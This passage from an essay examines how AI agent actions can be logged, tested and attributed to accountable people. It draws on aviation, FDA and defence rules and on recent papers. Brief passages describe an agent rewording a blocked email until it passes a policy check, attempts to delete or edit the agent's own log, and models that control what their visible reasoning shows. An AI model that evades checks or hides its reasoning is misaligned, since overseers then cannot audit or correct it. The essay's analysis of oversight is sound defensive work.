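The paper also describes stronger versions, in which each writer signs its entries or an external service stores evidence of the log's state. If the gateway sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every minute, an intruder can rewrite without detection only the entries made since the last transmission. No form of hashing can reveal an event that the gateway never recorded.

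### A test plan for the recorder

A test plan therefore has to look for missing events as well as altered ones. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Property | What the testers do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Run 1,000 scripted actions, including some that fail and some that the gateway refuses. | Every action appears exactly once, with every field as scripted. |
| No way around the recorder | Have the agent delete a row through a script, a scheduled job and a second agent. | Each attempt either fails or appears in the log. |
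| Order | Run 200 pairs of actions 50 milliseconds apart through two gateways, one with its clock set two seconds slow. | The log shows every pair in the right order and flags the slow clock. |
| Tamper detection | Make each change in the previous table, except the last, to a copy of the log. | The checking program reports every change. |
| Separation | Use the agent's own credentials to try to stop, edit and delete the log. | Every attempt fails and leaves an entry. |
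| Storage failure | Fill the disk, cut the network and stop the recorder in the middle of a run. | No command runs without a stored entry, no earlier entry disappears, and an alert arrives within 60 seconds. |
| Reconstruction | Give an engineer who has not seen the script only the log and related records, with four hours to answer ten questions. | At least nine answers are correct. |

To check that the log is complete, the testers need a second source, because missing entries can't be found from the log alone. They can compare it with the script and with the database's own list of changes. Finding all 1,000 actions in the log would still be consistent with the gateway missing up to about 0.3 per cent of similar actions.

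The test of order addresses a common fault in logs sorted by time. If two servers' clocks differ by two seconds, the log can show the agent deleting a record before anybody asked it to. Accuracy of one second is enough for an aircraft recorder but not for an agent, which may issue dozens of commands in that time. Numbering the entries from a single counter solves the problem, though it can slow the system down.

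The storage test assumes that the agent should stop if it can't record what it does. This is reasonable for an agent that deletes data, but an aircraft keeps flying when its recorder fails, and a hospital would probably want a system that warns of cardiac arrest to keep running when its logging fails. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires the documentation to specify how the system handles such failures, where applicable, but lets the provider choose how to handle them.

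The reconstruction exercise is the closest to validation, since it tests whether the log is useful to the people who will need it. A second scenario in *Audit Trails* suggests questions for the exercise. A bank's assistant recommends a mortgage, and the bank's underwriters later tell the customer that it is unsuitable. The bank needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions and settings it had, who had approved them, and whether anybody had made an emergency change. In many organisations, this information is scattered across several tools and email threads. An engineer with unlimited time might still piece it together, so the exercise needs a deadline.

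The paper only sketches how its log would help in this case and does not report a trial with investigators. It acknowledges that a log establishes the order of events but not their causes, and that the bank would still have to interview staff. Whether such records can support a legal finding is a separate question.

Passing the test once is not enough, because a software update can later break a field, just as a mechanic can shift the aileron sensor. The company could inject ten known events every day and check that they arrive, and repeat the full plan after every change to the gateway. Somebody should also read a sample of ordinary entries, because a "logging active" indicator, like the crew's daily check, shows only that the recorder is running.

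### Cost, privacy and hindsight

Flight data take up little space. The fastest standard format in the FAA's guidance stores 1,024 12-bit values every second, so 25 hours fit into about 138 megabytes. An AI agent can easily produce more. If it takes 1,000 steps a day and processes 400 kilobytes of text at each step, a full six-month record comes to about 73 gigabytes. But most of that text repeats from step to step, and storing only what is new, say 8 kilobytes a step, reduces the total to about 1.5 gigabytes.

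The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that logging adds complexity and cost and can reduce a system's performance. Storage is probably a smaller expense than protecting the logs, keeping them readable as the software changes, and learning to interpret them. A small company might reasonably keep logs only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A complete log of the discharge assistant would contain the medical details of every patient it wrote for, and anyone who broke into the log could read them. The log for a biometric system has to include the faces that led to a match, even if the match was wrong. Logs can also record how employees work, which their employer might use against them.

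One partial remedy in *Audit Trails* is to put only hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter control. The hospital can then also erase a patient's text from the restricted store when the law requires it, without breaking the chain, because the chain contains only the text's hash.

Hashing doesn't make data anonymous, however. An intruder who finds the hash of a five-digit customer number can hash all 100,000 possible numbers and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by combining each number with a secret random value before hashing it. Redacting a record to a summary loses information, as filtering a signal can. The FAA allows filtering only if the airline can reconstruct the original signal, and nobody can reconstruct a patient's question from a one-line summary after the full text is deleted.

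The hardest problem is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft says developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". A log can therefore pass every planned test and still lack a field that an investigator needs.

Aviation had the same difficulty. Its list was fixed for any particular aircraft, but regulators kept extending it:

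| Date of manufacture | Minimum number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Up to 11 October 1991 | 18 or 22, depending on equipment |
| After 11 October 1991 | 34 |
| After 18 August 2000 | 57 |
| After 19 August 2002 | 88 |

Three further parameters, all related to the rudder system, apply only to the Boeing 737. The FAA added them after investigators linked that aircraft's rudder to two fatal crashes in the 1990s. heise online's *Missing link* likewise reports that the rules have grown stricter partly because accidents revealed weaknesses. It also notes that modern recorders store more than 1,000 parameters, so investigators often have far more than the legal minimum.

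An AI company could copy both habits. It could keep a detailed record for 30 days and a smaller, fixed set of fields for six months or longer, and preserve the detailed record as soon as someone reports harm. This would work for a deleted database, but not for the delayed follow-ups, because the safety office noticed them only after several months.

The company could also adopt a process control: "Within 30 days of every incident, the team shall list each question that it could not answer from the log, and either add a field or record the reason for not adding one." An auditor can check whether the team does this. The control would not help the investigators of the first incident, and it would improve the log slowly at a company that has few incidents or does not share what it learns. Aviation's list grew because public bodies investigated crashes and regulators then changed the rules for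 every airline.

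## Whether a log can answer the questions asked of it

The log entry shows that an agent deleted 14 rows for customer 80417, and the hash chain shows that nobody has edited the entry since. If a court asks whether the company destroyed invoices that tax law required it to keep, the log can't settle the question, because deleting 14 marketing preferences would have produced the same entry as deleting 14 invoices.

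A record has integrity if nobody has altered it, and it is adequate for a question if somebody can work out the answer from its contents. Hash chains and signatures help with integrity but not with adequacy.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that shows when a log cannot settle a claim. Suppose two possible histories would leave identical records, but a claim is true in one and false in the other. A rule that reads only those records must give the same verdict on both, so "true" and "false" would each be wrong for one of them, and the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

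Logging more events doesn't necessarily help. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied. A company could log ten million deletions and still be unable to answer the court if it never recorded what kind of data the agent deleted.

### Legal categories and relations

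Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for which records can support a legal finding. Under this criterion, a record is enough to answer a question if some procedure can compute the correct answer from the record's contents for every case in the question's scope. The criterion covers only yes-or-no findings about specific events, not fairness, robustness or explainability, which require an evaluation or statistics about many events.

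Each finding concerns whether an event in a certain legal category had a certain relation to another event. According to the criterion, a record can be used to determine this only if it contains both the category and the relation. The category might be "tax record" or "protected health data". The relation might be that one document derives from another, or that a permission was valid when the agent used it.

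Janssen applies the criterion to four questions. In each case, the log stores only the action, its time and whether the system permitted it. The examples here are invented.

| Question | Example | Missing from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation? | An agent emails a file. | Whether the file held protected data, and whether the address was external |
| Could a human have intervened? | An agent deletes 14 rows. | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had |
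| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent reads a confidential file, and another writes to a trader. | Whether the message drew on the file |
| Was delegated authority valid? | An agent uses a permission that a manager granted last month. | The permission's scope, its expiry date and any revocation |

A missing category is often the easier gap to fill. If the company kept a copy of the emailed file, a lawyer can read it months later and decide whether the data were protected. Janssen allows for this by accepting any "functionally equivalent form" of the category. But if the log holds only the file's hash and the company has erased the text, nobody can classify the data.

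Relations are harder to add later because they often depend on circumstances that existed only briefly. Suppose a manager revokes an agent's permission at 14:01, but the gateway updates its list of permissions only every five minutes. At 14:03 the gateway, still using the old list, lets the agent delete the rows and correctly records "allowed". Only a separate, timed record of the revocation would show that the agent no longer had authority. Similarly, a supervisor warned 30 milliseconds before the deletion could not have prevented it with a stop command that takes two seconds. To establish this, an investigator would need the times of both the warning and the deletion.

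### One claim and four emails

Zhao uses an invented case to show how several records can settle a question about authority. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao first narrows this to something an auditor can check. For every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person must have approved a permission beforehand that covers the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each keep their own log.

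| What the auditor finds | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|
| All three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server recorded the approval first. | Complied |
| The gateway delivered the email, and the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation. The server's log is complete and contains no permission. | Violated |
| The agent's entry names no permission, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. | Undecidable |
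| The gateway delivered an email that is missing from the agent's signed log. Other people may use the same account. | Undecidable |

The email with only a chat confirmation is enough to disprove the firm's claim. To prove the claim, the auditor would need evidence about every relevant email in March. Reporting a violation for the email with the lost server log would be a mistake, since the permission may have existed, but the firm's failure to keep the log is a separate finding.

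The agent's log passes every integrity check even though an email is missing from it. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on logs that an agent's own software keeps. A hash chain over such a log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

### What the criterion leaves open

Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient. An employee could label tax records as marketing data, and anyone checking the log would then get a clear but false answer. Janssen writes that the criterion provides "legibility, not truthfulness". A record that meets it can also be incomplete, or reach someone who acts on it too late.

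Part of the criterion is true almost by definition, because a record can't supply a fact that it doesn't contain or imply. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if companies' records already include categories and relations. In a planned experiment that would help to settle this, three panels of experts would answer the four questions about the same cases with "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". One panel would see only a basic log, the second would also see how data flowed between events, and the third would see the legal categories as well. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial.

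Janssen had not recruited the panels by July 2026, and no results appear to have come out by early December. So it is unknown how often experts can fill the gaps from context, for instance by guessing what a file called "patients_march.csv" contains.

A company can test its own records sooner. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting fields or whole logs and checking the auditor's verdicts. An auditor who reports a violation after the field needed to prove it has been deleted is guessing. Zhao has not run this test either.

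### An information barrier between two agents

Banks separate staff who know about a planned takeover from staff who trade shares. Janssen considers the same barrier between two AI agents. Agent A may read confidential files in a "deal room", and Agent B may send messages to the trading desk. The system permits each action, so checking them one at a time reveals nothing wrong. The details below are invented.

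| Time | Basic log | Added by derivation tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | A reads a file on the takeover of Heron Foods. | The file is confidential. |
| 09:15 | A saves a note in a shared folder. | The note may derive from the file. |
| 09:16 | B reads the shared folder. | B has read the note. |
| 09:17 | B advises the trading desk to buy Heron shares. | The message may derive from the file. |

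The basic log is enough to raise a suspicion. But the folder also contains a newspaper article that recommends Heron, and B may have relied on that instead, in which case the log would look the same.

Derivation tracking software adds the missing relation by labelling the confidential file and copying the label to everything A writes after reading the file. When B reads A's note, the software starts labelling B's output as well. The gateway can then check each message to the trading desk for a label.

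The table uses "may" because a language model can draw on anything in its input, and the software can't tell which parts it used. If B sends 200 messages after reading the note, all 200 carry the label, even those unrelated to the note. So a label shows only that a breach was possible, although its absence is good evidence that the barrier held. Somebody would have to read the labelled messages to find out whether a breach occurred. The bank could avoid this by keeping B out of the folder.

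Even a missing label proves little if information can travel by a route that the software doesn't cover. Janssen's examples include tools whose workings nobody records, summaries that are no longer linked to their sources, and a person copying information from one screen to another.

Investigators may be able to recover some derivations afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote which part. In trials with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text fragments correctly. It could help if B had pasted A's words into its message, but would probably fail if B had rewritten them, because the new wording would carry B's signal.

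### Why one run may not be enough

An auditor can't answer some questions about the barrier from the log of a single run, however detailed the log is. Computer scientists call the sequence of states in one run a trace. A trace property is a condition that each run meets or fails by itself. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. An auditor can check whether a run meets this condition by reading its log from start to finish.

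A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs, or traces, that a system could produce. A trace property is a set of allowed traces, and a system satisfies it if all its possible traces are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed *sets* of traces, and the system's complete set of traces must be one of them. An average response time of less than one second across all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

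The strictest form of the information barrier, called noninterference, is also a hyperproperty. It requires that confidential information have no effect on what people outside the barrier see. Whether B's message about Heron is acceptable depends on what B would have sent if the takeover file had not existed, and the log of the actual run doesn't contain that.

Testers can produce the missing run themselves. They run the system twice with identical inputs, except that the deal room is empty the second time, and compare B's messages. If the system is otherwise deterministic, any difference proves a leak. A leak that affects one run in 100 has about an 87 per cent chance of appearing in 200 pairs of runs. If B's wording varies at random, the testers have to repeat each version many times, as the hospital would with its fixed cases.

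Other hyperproperties are harder still to check. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) describes a security rule that requires every run to look to outsiders like some run that started from a public state. A monitor can never establish by observation alone whether a system follows this rule, because a run with no match so far may get one later, and even if every run so far has a match, a later run may not.

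The solution is to give the monitor some knowledge of how the system works. Chalupa and colleagues give it a function that generates every run that could have started from a public state, so the monitor can look for a match without waiting. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) extracts a model of a program's possible paths from the program itself. This suits ordinary software, which branches differently on different inputs, but is unlikely to help much with a neural network.

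Derivation tracking avoids having to determine whether B's message would have been different without the file, which depends on a run that never happened. It instead tracks whether the message descends from the file under the labelling rule, which is a fact about one run that an enriched log can contain.

The two questions can have different answers. A message can carry a label even though the file made no difference to it. A secret can also affect a message that has no label. Suppose A normally posts a daily note about Heron and stops when the takeover talks begin. B notices the silence and advises the desk to buy. The secret affected B's advice, but no document passed between them, so there was nothing to label. A pair of test runs could reveal this leak, so a bank that relies on labels should run paired tests as well.

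### "Why did it do that?"

After an agent deletes the wrong records, people usually want to know why. Janssen's criterion doesn't cover that question because the answer is a cause or a reason rather than a yes or no.

One approach is to replay the run. Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses randomness, and that failing to do so where it matters is malpractice. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so engineers would have to store the number that determines the random choices. They would also need the exact system configuration and every response the agent received from its tools, because a web page or database may have changed since. Even then, small rounding differences between computers sometimes change the output.

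An exact replay reproduces the deletion but doesn't explain it. The investigator can learn more by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the agent had read a support ticket with the comment "old account, clean up". The investigator runs the case 100 times with the comment and 100 times without it. The agent deletes the records in 83 of the runs with the comment and 4 of the runs without it. (These figures are invented.) The difference is strong evidence that the comment makes deletion more likely. It doesn't prove that the comment caused the original deletion, since the agent sometimes deletes the records without it.

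Investigators also need to know what information the agent had when it acted. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) proposes recording the chain of inputs that led to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, including where data pass from one organisation to another. In the deletion case, this record would include the ticket and the customer database, the deletion, and a billing system that stopped sending invoices as a result.

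Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways to record the chain. Developers can build recording into each application, which keeps the record focused but misses whatever they didn't anticipate. Or the operating system can record every flow of data, which misses less but can produce an enormous record. In both cases, the records may later expose the organisations that keep them to liability, so the records' accuracy needs independent checks.

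The chain should include failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocked an agent's email. The agent changed the text, tried again and received human approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the policy.

Decision provenance shows what an agent received, but not which of those inputs it relied on. If the agent read 40 documents before deleting the records, the chain lists all 40.

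Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can store this text with each action. The agent might have written, "Customer 80417 is a duplicate of 80471, so I will delete it." An investigator can check whether the two accounts were duplicates, and may find the mistake within minutes. But the model generated this text too, and may not have mentioned everything that influenced it. Kroll warns that explanations can be "just-so" stories, and that a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

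A tester can verify that the system stores written reasoning for every action, but not that the reasoning is the true cause of the action. Written reasoning is therefore best treated as evidence that suggests what to check and carries more weight when other evidence supports it.

### Whether opacity is a choice

Some critics conclude that logging can't make neural networks accountable. An investigator could have every input, every output and all the weights, and still be unable to say why the network produced one answer rather than another.

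Kroll calls it a category error to look for understanding in a system's machinery instead of in the decisions people made about it. People can understand a system through its design, which includes its goals, the alternatives its makers rejected and their reasons for thinking it fit for use. They can also measure its inputs, outputs and effects. An advertising company may be unable to say why it showed a particular person a particular advert, but Kroll regards that as a design choice. On this view, a company that deploys a system it can't justify has chosen not to find out enough about it. Kroll accepts that learned models are generally hard to understand mechanically, and wants policy to focus on documented assumptions and tests instead of an explanation for each output.

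Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the roughly 615,000 lines of code that the social network X published in 2025 for the system that chooses which posts people see. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through the code until they reached its source or something X had left out. They found 13 such gaps in code that the published system uses.

Most of the gaps support Kroll. For example, the code contains 30 weights that determine how much a like, a reply or a report counts, but all are set to zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere. X could publish these values, so the opacity is its choice, though it may have good reasons for it, such as protecting trade secrets or making the system harder to manipulate.

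The labels from X's language model, Grok, are a harder case. Grok can mark a post as spam or low quality, and the code can filter out posts marked as spam. The release doesn't define either label. Bekavac and Mayer argue that even publishing Grok's instructions and weights would not make the labels reproducible, because the model may label the same post differently the next time. X could reduce this problem by storing each label and the settings that produced it. But even reproducing a label exactly would not give a reason to a user whose post was hidden, because the working definition of "spam" is whatever the model has learned.

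Kroll's reply still holds for the system as a whole. X could have people classify 10,000 posts, compare their judgments with Grok's labels, and publish the error rates by language and political view. Those rates would show whether the filter is fit for use, even though they wouldn't explain any single label. The reply is weaker for someone who wants to know why their post was hidden. Rerunning the filter on reworded versions of the post could show which phrases matter, but not why the model learned to treat them as signs of spam.

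The same distinction applies to the deleted customer records. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to explain fully why the model issued that command. But the company can be expected to explain why the agent had permission to delete records without human approval, what tests it had passed, and who decided they were enough. People made those decisions, so the company can't blame the neural network if it fails to explain them.

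## Attributing a decision to a named person

A court cannot ask people to explain their decisions until it knows who they are. Attribution in the strict sense links an act to an identified person who had authority for it at the time. A link to the company alone may be enough to claim damages, but not to ask someone why they made the decision.

The log entry for the deleted records names a support employee and shows that rule 12 allowed the deletion without human approval. With a few more invented details, four people have some connection to it:

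| Relation to the deletion | Person | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to cause it | A former colleague | Wrote the comment "old account, clean up" |
| Approved the rule behind it | The operations manager | Signed rule 12, which lets the agent delete up to 20 rows without asking |
| Had authority for it | The support employee | Told the agent to close this customer's account, as the job allows |
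| Is to blame for it | An engineer | Knew that the agent often deleted invoices with closed accounts, and told nobody |

The comment made the deletion more likely but did not authorise anything. Signing rule 12 was a separate act and needs its own attribution. An approval doesn't guarantee attribution, because a manager whose powers expired last month may still be able to click the approval button. Blame requires a fault, which a forum can usually judge only after hearing from the people involved.

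### How three sectors record who decided

Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. In an emergency the pilot may depart from the rules as far as necessary, but the FAA can then demand a written report. On scheduled airline flights, a dispatcher on the ground shares responsibility for planning, and the two sign a release only if both believe the flight can be made safely. The dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but may not delegate the authority to dispatch it.

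After aircraft maintenance, the person who approves the work signs an entry with a description of the work, the date and their certificate number. An inspector can use the number to check whether the certificate covers that type of work. By signing, the person approves the aircraft's return to service only for the work described, so a mechanic who signs for a tyre change does not vouch for the engine.

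Makers of drugs and medical devices follow 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's 1997 rule on electronic records and signatures. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. Each signature belongs to one person, and the company may never reassign it. Only that person may use it, so an AI agent that signed a record with an employee's password would probably break the rule even if the employee had asked it to.

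Part 11 also requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means. When somebody changes an entry, a time-stamped audit trail must preserve the old one, although the FDA announced in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit trail requirement.

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, is a bill that would set a comparable rule for weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets. It would require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that a "designated commander" is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. The military would have to keep records of the commander's name, target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, detailed enough for a later review of compliance.

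The bill also addresses the vagueness of the Department's 2020 principles. It would instruct the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing them and to issue guidance on what "testable" means.

Two of the bill's definitions weaken the link between a decision and a named person. The designated commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon, who may be far removed from any decision to fire. The bill also sets no limit on the size of a "class of engagements", so one person could be named for every strike in a campaign. Senator Schiff's office (2026) promises human responsibility for "any lethal technology", but the bill exempts mines, cyber capabilities and systems that only identify potential targets.

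Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. In June, LegiScan's *Comments* page showed no further step and no other sponsor. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

The committee has instead backed a draft of the annual defence bill that largely follows a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would require weapons to allow "commanders and operators to exercise ultimate human responsibility" and the military to keep records of target selection. Liang doesn't mention a requirement to name a commander for each engagement. The U.S. House's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would require procedures to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising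 force, which could produce several names for one strike. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put such safeguards into the defence bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

### Five conditions that a tester can check

These rules suggest five conditions for a valid attribution. The numbers in the tests are illustrative.

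| Condition | What the testers do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | Take 200 decisions from the log and look up each identifier in the staff records. | Each identifier belonged to exactly one person on that date. |
| Authority in scope | Attempt 50 acts just outside a limit, such as deleting 21 rows when the limit is 20. | The system refuses all 50. |
| Authority unrevoked | Revoke a permission while somebody is using it, in 100 trials. | No act succeeds more than five seconds after the revocation. |
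| Approval after the evidence | Try to approve 20 releases before their last test has finished, and 20 afterwards. | The system rejects the first 20 and accepts the others. |
| Exact version | Approve a configuration, change one character and try to deploy it. | The system blocks the deployment. |

Testing the second and third conditions requires a record of who held which powers and when. A staff directory that lists only current roles can't show whether the operations manager had authority over deletions last March.

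Existing practice is weakest on the fourth condition. A maintenance entry records the date but not the time, and Part 11 requires the time of a signature but does not require anyone to compare it with the evidence. Many AI platforms could not start the last two tests, because only 8 of the 27 model and agent platforms in Azarang's survey record by default who approved a release and when.

### An agent that uses a shared account

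Suppose 40 employees give instructions to the records agent, which reaches the database through a single service account called "svc-records". The database log shows only that svc-records deleted 14 rows.

The account fails the identity condition. Testers could ask ten employees to delete one record each, in random order, and then ask an engineer to match each deletion to an employee. With only the database log, the engineer would have to guess, and on average would get one match right. The gateway's log can show who made each deletion if it stores the employee's name with each command.

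The account's permissions are a more serious problem, because it must have every permission that any of the 40 employees needs. An employee who is only allowed to read records could then delete them by asking the agent to do it. To prevent this, the gateway has to check the employee's permissions as well as the account's.

Revoking one employee's access is also awkward. If an employee leaves, disabling svc-records would stop the other 39 from working, so the company will probably close only that employee's login. But a job the employee started on Friday may keep running over the weekend, after their authority to run it has ended.

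The account name also doesn't show the agent's version. The agent that passed its tests in March and a modified one in April would both appear as svc-records. An approval record that names only the account therefore can't meet the fifth condition, and nobody can tell which test report to compare the approval time with.

The usual remedy is a token, a short-lived digital pass that can name both the employee and the agent. Anyone who steals a token can act in the employee's name, so attribution depends on how well the company protects it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. According to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens.

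### An agent that delegates to others

Suppose the support employee asks the records agent to remove duplicate accounts. The records agent asks a second agent to find them, and the second agent passes its list to a third, run by an outside supplier, which deletes the accounts. An investigator can attribute the deletion to the employee only if the records cover every permission in the chain. If the record of each step is complete 98 per cent of the time, and the gaps are independent, the records of a five-step chain are complete only about 90 per cent of the time.

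RFC 8693, an extension to the widely used access standard OAuth, supports such chains. Its tokens can list every agent in the chain, but a service deciding whether to allow an action must consider only the original user and the current agent. The earlier agents are listed only for information. The database might therefore accept a deletion from the third agent even though the second had permission only to read. To prevent this, the server that issues the tokens must never grant an agent more permissions than the previous one had.

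Revocation can also take longer than one token's lifetime to take effect. If each token lasts five minutes and nobody checks with the issuer that the original permission still stands, the first agent can pass on its authority just before its token expires, and the second can do the same. The third agent could then still be deleting records almost 15 minutes after the employee lost the right to delete them. A tester can measure this delay by revoking the first permission and timing how long it takes until the last successful deletion.

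Even if every token is valid, the instruction can change along the way. The employee had authority to remove duplicates, but customer 80417 may not have been a duplicate. In that case nobody in the chain had authority to delete the record, and the correct finding is that no valid attribution exists. The company still has to explain why its agents could act without authority, but it shouldn't attribute the deletion to the nearest employee in the chain.

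NIST treats much of this as unsettled. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* for advice on how an agent should act "on behalf of" someone, how to revoke its credentials, and how to tie its actions to a human authorisation that the person can't later deny. They propose to build and document a working example for agents inside companies, but the first phase excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it might not cover the supplier's agent.

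The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a conference talk. The notice still described the project as "planned" in November. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a blog series, continued NIST's work in October. A company that deploys delegating agents now has parts of a solution, such as OAuth, but no finished NIST guide to combining them.

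### What coding agents record and what their terms require

Programmers already use agents that write code and propose changes to shared projects. On GitHub, a popular site for such work, a proposed change is called a pull request, and merging it adds the change to the project. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the behavior of four of these products to the companies' terms on responsibility. Farrag and Saber collected 121 documents, including 18 policy documents from seven companies, and mapped them onto nine steps, from assigning a task to deploying the result.

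The terms generally make the user responsible for the output as a whole, without mentioning the steps at which anyone could check it. The clearest conflict is at Cursor, whose terms make users "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with" its suggestions. But Cursor also offers a feature in which an agent assesses a change's risk and approves the change if the risk is below a level the user set earlier. The resulting approval doesn't show whether a person or the agent judged the change.

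Under the five conditions, a user who set that level in January did not approve a particular change in June. At most, the user approved a rule, as the operations manager did with rule 12. The terms can still make the user liable, because a contract can allocate risk even if no one decided on the change. The feature is optional, and it withholds approval if another AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a person.

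GitHub keeps a clearer division between its own agent and the people who use it. The agent can't approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who requested the work can't approve it either. But on 1 September, GitHub announced that administrators can let its AI reviewer approve changes. The option is off by default.

Farrag and Saber found no record in any of the documents showing that users had carried out the checks the terms require. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review but has no field for whether it was an approval or a comment. Part 11 solves this problem by requiring each signature to state its meaning. Because GitHub's log keeps these events for only 180 days, Farrag and Saber conclude that nobody could tell from the published record who endorsed a change seven months earlier.

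That conclusion is too strong for GitHub as a whole. Its pull request pages distinguish approvals from comments, so an investigator with access to the project could often find the approver there. Its API also gives the hash of the version reviewed, which helps with the fifth condition, but an approval may still count after somebody adds new code. Projects can cancel outdated approvals automatically, though Farrag and Saber infer that this setting is off by default.

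Their broader point still holds, because even a complete approval record does not show that the approver read the change. They also cite Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Among those that people merged, 5.5 per cent had no visible trace of interaction, though somebody may still have read them.

The comparison covers documents from one date in August, not what programmers do. Claims that something is missing from documentation are also easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber originally made eight such claims about specific products, and other readers refuted five. Further readings supported the finding that no record shows the required checks.

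### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that for certain acts of a learning machine, no person is responsible, so a correct name does not exist. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It has roughly these steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
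2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, and not only on rules that people wrote.
3. Its makers and operators therefore can't predict or control some of its acts.
4. The machine can't bear responsibility either.
5. So nobody is responsible for those acts.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that the programmers, the commander and the machine all fail this test. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong target, the commander did not determine which target it chose, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

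The third step is weaker for systems that people have tested. Suppose trials show that the records agent makes one wrong deletion in 1,000, and it makes 5,000 deletions a month. The manager who signs rule 12 can't predict which deletions will be wrong, but can expect about five a month and decide whether that is acceptable. This gives the manager control over the policy, though not over each deletion. The argument still applies to kinds of failure that no reasonable test would have revealed.

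Farrag and Saber make a similar distinction about Cursor's approving agent. The documents show that a person set only the risk level and did not assess the change. Farrag and Saber can't say whether a responsibility gap exists, because they don't know whether that person could have predicted what the agent would approve.

Another reply is to challenge the first step. Organisations can assign responsibility in advance to whoever holds a certain role, as aviation does with the pilot in command. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a high-ranking person could voluntarily accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon before its use, even without any other causal link to what it later does. The HALO Act would impose similar responsibility by law, holding the commander accountable regardless of how much the AI contributed.

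This works well for some kinds of responsibility. A person can accept a duty to explain what happened, and a company can accept a duty to pay, without having control over the particular act. But signing a form can't make anyone blameworthy. If a commander took every reasonable precaution and the weapon still killed civilians, punishing the commander would give people someone to blame without showing that anyone had done wrong. Sparrow could reply that his argument requires responsibility to be assigned fairly, and that this would not be fair.

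### When a role is only a name

The principle that humans remain accountable, in Bovens's sense, requires an actor who answers to a forum. It does not require somebody to be to blame for every failure. Assignment by role can provide the actor, and the reply to Matthias is strong enough for that purpose. Whether the assignment satisfies the principle depends on the powers that come with the role.

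Suppose a company appoints a junior employee as "accountable officer" for 60 agents. The employee has a unique login and written authority over releases, and signs each exact version after the tests finish. This meets all five conditions. But if the employee refuses to sign, a director deploys the agent anyway, so the employee is accountable for decisions that someone else makes.

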